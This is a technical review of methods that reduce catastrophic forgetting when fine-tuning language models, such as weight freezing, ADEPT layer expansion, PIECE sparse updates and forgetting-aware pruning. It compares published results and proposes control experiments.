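The mask $m$ takes one bit per weight, or 1 GB. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025) freezes weights while teaching a model a new language. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the norm of its inputs on a small sample of old data. Freezing all the lower layers would also save time, which freezing scattered weights does not, because backpropagation could stop at the lowest trained layer.

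Scaling the learning rate matrix by matrix, as ADEPT does, is a milder form of freezing and needs only one score per matrix.

ADEPT also adds new layers. It copies the $k$ layers with the lowest importance, freezes the whole original model and trains only the copies:

$$S_k = \underset{|S| = k}{\arg\min} \sum_{l \in S} I^{(l)}$$

Removing the copied layers restores the original model exactly, but the model needs more compute and memory to run while they are in place. In LLaMA3-8B, eight copied layers add about 1.7 billion weights, an increase of 22%.

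The last option is to train without restrictions and then undo some of the changes:

$$\theta_i = \theta_i^* + m_i\,\big(\theta_i^{\text{tuned}} - \theta_i^*\big)$$

This needs only the weights from before and after training, and trying another mask does not require another training run.

### Scaling gradients under Adam

Multiplying a weight's gradient by a small number looks equivalent to lowering its learning rate, but under Adam it is not. Because Adam divides the average gradient $m$ by the root of the average squared gradient $v$, a constant factor $c$ cancels:

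$$\frac{c\,m}{\sqrt{c^2 v} + \epsilon} \approx \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Only a factor of zero, or one small enough for the tiny constant $\epsilon$ to matter, reliably holds the weight back.

This could affect the method of Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, which multiplies each gradient by $1 - R_i$, where $R_i$ is the weight's relevance to earlier tasks. The team computes relevance by starting from the score of the predicted token and dividing it backwards among the inputs and weights that produced it. For a matrix $W$ with input $P$ and output $C = PW$, the weights receive half of the output's relevance:

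$$R(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, W \odot \left[P^{\top}\,\frac{R(C)}{C}\right]$$

Suppose inputs of 1 and 2 are multiplied by weights of 4 and 1 and summed, giving an output of 6, and that this output has a relevance of 6. The weights then receive relevance scores of 2 and 1, and the inputs share the other 3. The score resembles weight times gradient, with $R(C)/C$ in place of the gradient.

The scores for each task come from a model tuned on that task alone, so the method needs an extra training run per task. On seven varied tasks in a row, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 42.0 with this protection and 36.5 with ordinary training. The rival methods did worse than ordinary training: 33.4 for replay of earlier tasks, 33.1 for freezing the bottom layers and 22.7 for elastic weight consolidation. This suggests that the rivals' settings were poorly chosen. Liu and colleagues tested only the tasks in the sequence,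 so their results do not show whether the method preserves general knowledge.

### ADEPT's training results

Zhang and colleagues trained models on about 15 billion tokens of mathematical or medical text. For replay, they mixed in general web text, which made up about a tenth of the total. The table shows MMLU as the general measure and one test from the domain.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, maths: MMLU | GSM8K | Qwen3-1.7B, medicine: MMLU | MedQA | LLaMA3-8B, medicine: MMLU | MedQA |
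|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.57 | 57.62 | 62.57 | 48.39 | 65.33 | 58.91 |
| Full tuning | 60.07 | 51.86 | 59.44 | 48.45 | 59.15 | 59.23 |
| Replay | 60.69 | 54.74 | 60.52 | 49.00 | 59.98 | 59.07 |
| LoRA | 60.07 | 59.50 | 57.31 | 47.29 | 64.34 | 58.84 |
| ADEPT | 62.62 | 70.51 | 62.80 | 50.75 | 65.17 | 61.17 |

ADEPT scored best in every column among the trained models, and its MMLU scores stayed within 0.3 points of the original model's. It was also the fastest to train. On eight H800 GPUs, medical training of LLaMA3-8B took 3 days and 19 hours with ADEPT, 7 days and 22 hours with full tuning, and slightly longer still with LoRA. ADEPT's trained layers are near the top of the model, so backpropagation can stop early.

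The baselines were weak, however. Full tuning on mathematical text made Qwen3-1.7B worse at mathematics, so something was wrong with that run. The paper lists a single starting learning rate, 0.00003, for all its training, and a lower rate might have helped full tuning on both tests.

### Layer choice in ADEPT

To test whether the choice of layers matters, the team added four layers to Qwen3-1.7B in different places and trained it on medical text. The original model has 28 layers, numbered from 0.

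| Layers copied | MMLU | MedQA | CMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced: 6, 13, 20, 27 | 59.06 | 48.78 | 64.25 |
| Evenly spaced in the first 16: 3, 7, 11, 15 | 59.60 | 48.78 | 64.07 |
| Evenly spaced near the end: 15, 19, 23, 27 | 61.60 | 49.32 | 65.55 |
| Lowest scores by removal: 22, 23, 25, 27 | 62.80 | 50.75 | 65.43 |
| Lowest scores by weight times gradient: 23, 24, 25, 27 | 62.63 | 50.19 | 63.85 |
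| Lowest scores by Fisher information: 23, 24, 25, 26 | 61.84 | 49.15 | 64.13 |

Adding capacity to late layers clearly worked better than adding it to early ones. There is weaker evidence that choosing layers with the map works better than simply preferring late ones. Evenly spaced late layers did about as well as the Fisher selection and had the best score on CMB. The comparison also omits the obvious baseline of copying the last four layers.

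The adaptive learning rates complicate the comparison too. Without them, the layers chosen by removal did no better on MMLU and MedQA than evenly spaced late layers. If the evenly spaced runs also lacked adaptive rates, using the map to choose layers did not improve scores on these two tests.

Another experiment suggests that freezing the original model provides most of the protection. The team copied the 16 least important of LLaMA3-8B's 32 layers, which must include many of middling importance, yet MMLU was still 65.12 and MedQA rose to 61.92. In Qwen3-1.7B, however, copying 16 layers lowered MMLU to 60.96.

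The ablation meant to show the value of adding layers is unusable for Qwen3-1.7B. Its five scores are identical to those of the LoRA run in the main results, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

### Freezing the top weights or training them

*Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models via Selective Parameter Optimization* (Wan and Zhao, 2026) proposes freezing the most important weights and training the rest. Wang and colleagues' method, PIECE, trains only the most important 0.1% of weights and freezes everything else. Both papers report little forgetting.

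The two methods disagree less than they appear to because they measure importance on different data. Wan and Zhao average the absolute gradient of each weight over the Pile, so their score estimates how sensitive general performance is to that weight. PIECE scores weights on the new task, using either the empirical Fisher information (PIECE-F) or how consistently the new data pushes each weight in one direction (PIECE-S).

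Four invented weights show where the methods conflict. Each method here trains two of them.

| Weight | Score on general text | Score on medical text | Freeze the top half by general score | Train the top half by medical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | frozen | trained |
| B | 8 | 1 | frozen | frozen |
| C | 1 | 9 | trained | trained |
| D | 2 | 2 | trained | frozen |

The two methods differ on A, which matters for both domain and general text, and D, which matters for neither. A ranking could use both scores. Moving a weight by a small step $\eta$ in the helpful direction lowers the domain loss by about $|g_i|\,\eta$ and raises the general loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}F_i\,\eta^2$, where $F_i$ is its Fisher score on general text. Ranking weights by $|g_i|/F_i$, which neither method does, would therefore favour those that lower the domain loss most relative to how much they raise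 the general loss.

*Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) also notes that weights with large gradients on a new task may be ones the old abilities need, while weights the old abilities don't need may be useless for the new task. It finds that large gradients tend to fall on small weights. If small weights also matter less for pretrained abilities, this partly reconciles choosing weights by their gradients on the new task with choosing weights the old abilities don't need. Even so, the two approaches select quite different sets of weights.

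The evidence for freezing is much weaker than the evidence for PIECE. Wan and Zhao do not say what share of the weights they froze. Their method section describes freezing, but their results section describes a penalty and plots its loss during training, and their setup records Synaptic Intelligence instead of average gradients. Their baseline scores for LLaMA-3.2-3B, scoring times and storage figures are also identical to those of Song and colleagues, who used a penalty. Wan and Zhao report a perplexity of 4.62 on the Pile after medical tuning, against 4.64 in Song and colleagues' paper. These results may well come from a penalty, so they can't show that freezing works.

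### How much sparsity explains

Training only a few weights limits forgetting, regardless of which weights are chosen. If each trained weight moves about as far as it would in full tuning, training one in a thousand reduces the overall distance from the original model by a factor of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. Full tuning at a much lower learning rate would also keep the model close to the original, so it would be a useful comparison.

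Wang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on eight tasks in a row and used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to measure how much of its programming ability it kept. The figures here are averages over three task orders.

| Method | Share of weights trained | HumanEval | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tuning | 100% | 0.2 | 29.7 |
| LoRA on queries and values | adapters only | 28.7 | 40.8 |
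| Normalisation weights only | about 0.003% | 31.3 | 30.9 |
| MIGU | 0.1% | 2.0 | 42.0 |
| PIECE-F | 0.1% | 30.7 | 41.5 |
| PIECE-S | 0.1% | 34.2 | 46.5 |

MIGU, which selects weights by the size of the outputs they produce, is the most informative method to compare with PIECE-F. With the same share of weights trained (0.1%), the model learned the new tasks as well as it did with PIECE-F but lost nearly all its programming ability. Training only a few weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its existing abilities. But if MIGU reselected its weights for each batch, far more than 0.1% would have changed by the end, and the comparison would not be equal.

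The Qwen3-14B results are another reason not to attribute retention to sparsity alone. With one pass through each task instead of five, full tuning kept more programming ability than PIECE-F in all three task orders, and more than PIECE-S in two of them. Short training evidently protected the model about as well as freezing 99.9% of its weights.

None of these runs used a random 0.1% of the weights. *Model-Dowser* (2026), a study of models for images and text, compared its selected weights with random ones, but at shares larger than 0.1%.

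| Share trained | Earlier abilities, random | Earlier abilities, selected | New task, random | New task, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5 | 56.6 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| 50% | 39.2 | 47.5 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| 90% | 20.4 | 24.9 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Learning was nearly equal within each row, so the retention scores are comparable. With random selection, training 10% of the weights instead of 90% preserved 34 more points of earlier ability. Selecting weights by importance rather than at random preserved only two more points when training 10% of them, but eight more when training 50%.

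If language models behave the same way, sparsity could explain most of PIECE's low forgetting, although its choice of weights may still help the model learn. The same may apply to *From Parameters to Data* (2026), which froze the feed-forward parts and 90% of the attention heads and found much less forgetting than with full tuning or LoRA. Sparsity is a plausible explanation for Wan and Zhao's result only if their threshold froze most of the model, because freezing just the top tenth would leave 90% of the weights trainable.

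### Undoing changes after training

Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, decide which changes to undo without using any general text. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in weight $i$ and $\overline{|\theta^*|}$ is the average size of the original weights in its matrix, the score is

$$S_i = |\Delta_i| - \overline{|\theta^*|}\,\frac{|\Delta_i|}{|\theta_i^*|} = |\Delta_i|\left(1 - \frac{\overline{|\theta^*|}}{|\theta_i^*|}\right)$$

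They undo the changes with the lowest scores, usually 90% of them. In the form on the right, every weight smaller than average gets a negative score. If the original weights follow a bell curve, about 42% are larger than average, so the surviving 10% of changes are all to these larger weights. The method for new languages does nearly the opposite, since its scoring tends to freeze large weights. Both methods reportedly give good retention, so weight size alone is a doubtful guide to which weights need protection.

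Huang and colleagues tested Llama3-8B's general ability with MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and C-Eval, a Chinese exam. After full tuning on MedQA, the average score on these tests fell from 62.0 to 45.0. Undoing 90% of the weight changes brought it back to 61.7. The MedQA score, which measures overlap with the reference answers, rose from 63.6 to 64.3 when those changes were undone.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the new score. The simpler alternative keeps the largest 10% of changes, regardless of the original weights. After tuning on WikiQA, a question-answering dataset, the paper reports that alternative's general average as 62.1 in one table and 12.9 in another, apparently for the same setting. If the higher figure is right, the new score adds very little.

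### Comparisons that would credit the map

A method can reduce forgetting because its map is right, or merely because it keeps the model close to the original. Four comparisons would help to separate these explanations:

1. Protect the same number of weights, chosen at random within each type of matrix.
2. Shuffle the scores across layers, so that the value matrix of layer 3 might receive the scores of the value matrix of layer 20. The scores and their total stay the same, but the pattern across layers disappears.
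3. Give every weight the same penalty, with its strength tuned as carefully as the map's.
4. Mix general text into the domain data and train without a map.

All of them should reach the same domain accuracy, because a model that has learned less will usually have forgotten less. In practice, this means running each method at several strengths and plotting general performance against domain accuracy. If $G(a)$ is general performance at domain accuracy $a$, the map deserves credit for

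$$G_{\text{map}}(a) - \max\big(G_{\text{random}}(a),\; G_{\text{shuffled}}(a),\; G_{\text{uniform}}(a)\big)$$

This formula excludes replay because replay tests something else. A map could identify the right weights and still be less useful than mixing general text into the fine-tuning data.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled scores | Uniform penalty | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADEPT | no, but evenly spaced layers | no | no | general web text |
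| PIECE | no, but another 0.1% selection | no | no | earlier tasks only |
| Selective freezing | no | no | no | no |
| Forgetting-aware pruning | no | no | yes, at one strength | no |
| Attribution-guided tuning | no | no | no | earlier tasks only |

None of the five studies tested shuffled importance scores, and none tuned the competing methods to equal domain accuracy. The second omission matters less for ADEPT, which outperformed the competing methods at both learning and retention. PIECE's experiments replayed earlier tasks, which does not test whether replaying general text would protect programming ability. A random selection with equal quotas per layer, which the LoKI experiments lacked, would be a useful control here too.

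### Tuning an 8B model on medical text

Suppose someone wants Llama3-8B to answer medical questions and will accept a loss of at most two points on each of four general tests. Huang and colleagues got these results after tuning on MedQA.

| Method | MedQA | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 55.2 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 59.1 | 43.9 |
| Full tuning | 63.6 | 53.7 | 49.0 | 44.3 | 33.2 |
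| Full tuning with a uniform penalty | 60.6 | 64.6 | 75.1 | 52.9 | 40.4 |
| LoRA | 64.0 | 58.9 | 70.9 | 54.1 | 42.2 |
| LoRA, 3% of changes undone | 63.2 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 57.3 | 45.9 |
| Full tuning, 90% of changes undone | 64.3 | 66.4 | 77.3 | 57.3 | 45.9 |

Only the last two rows meet the limit. LoRA with 3% undone is the better starting point because it needs far less memory to train and scores only about one point lower on MedQA. Once part of the LoRA change is undone, the rest no longer fits into two thin matrices, so the user has to merge it into the model instead of keeping a small adapter.

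The recovery is surprisingly large, given that the undone changes account for only about 3% of the total squared change if they are of typical size. It is therefore worth also undoing a random 3% of the changes and running the same tests, which requires no further training. If the random version does as well, the scores are unnecessary.

If neither version stays within the limit, the next run should mix in about 10% general text or train only the attention projections, which caused little forgetting in some vision-language models. For a corpus of billions of medical tokens, there is better evidence for adding layers near the top of the frozen model, if the user can run a larger model. The user should try evenly spaced late layers first, and use an importance map only if the layers it selects do better in a short trial at the same medical accuracy.
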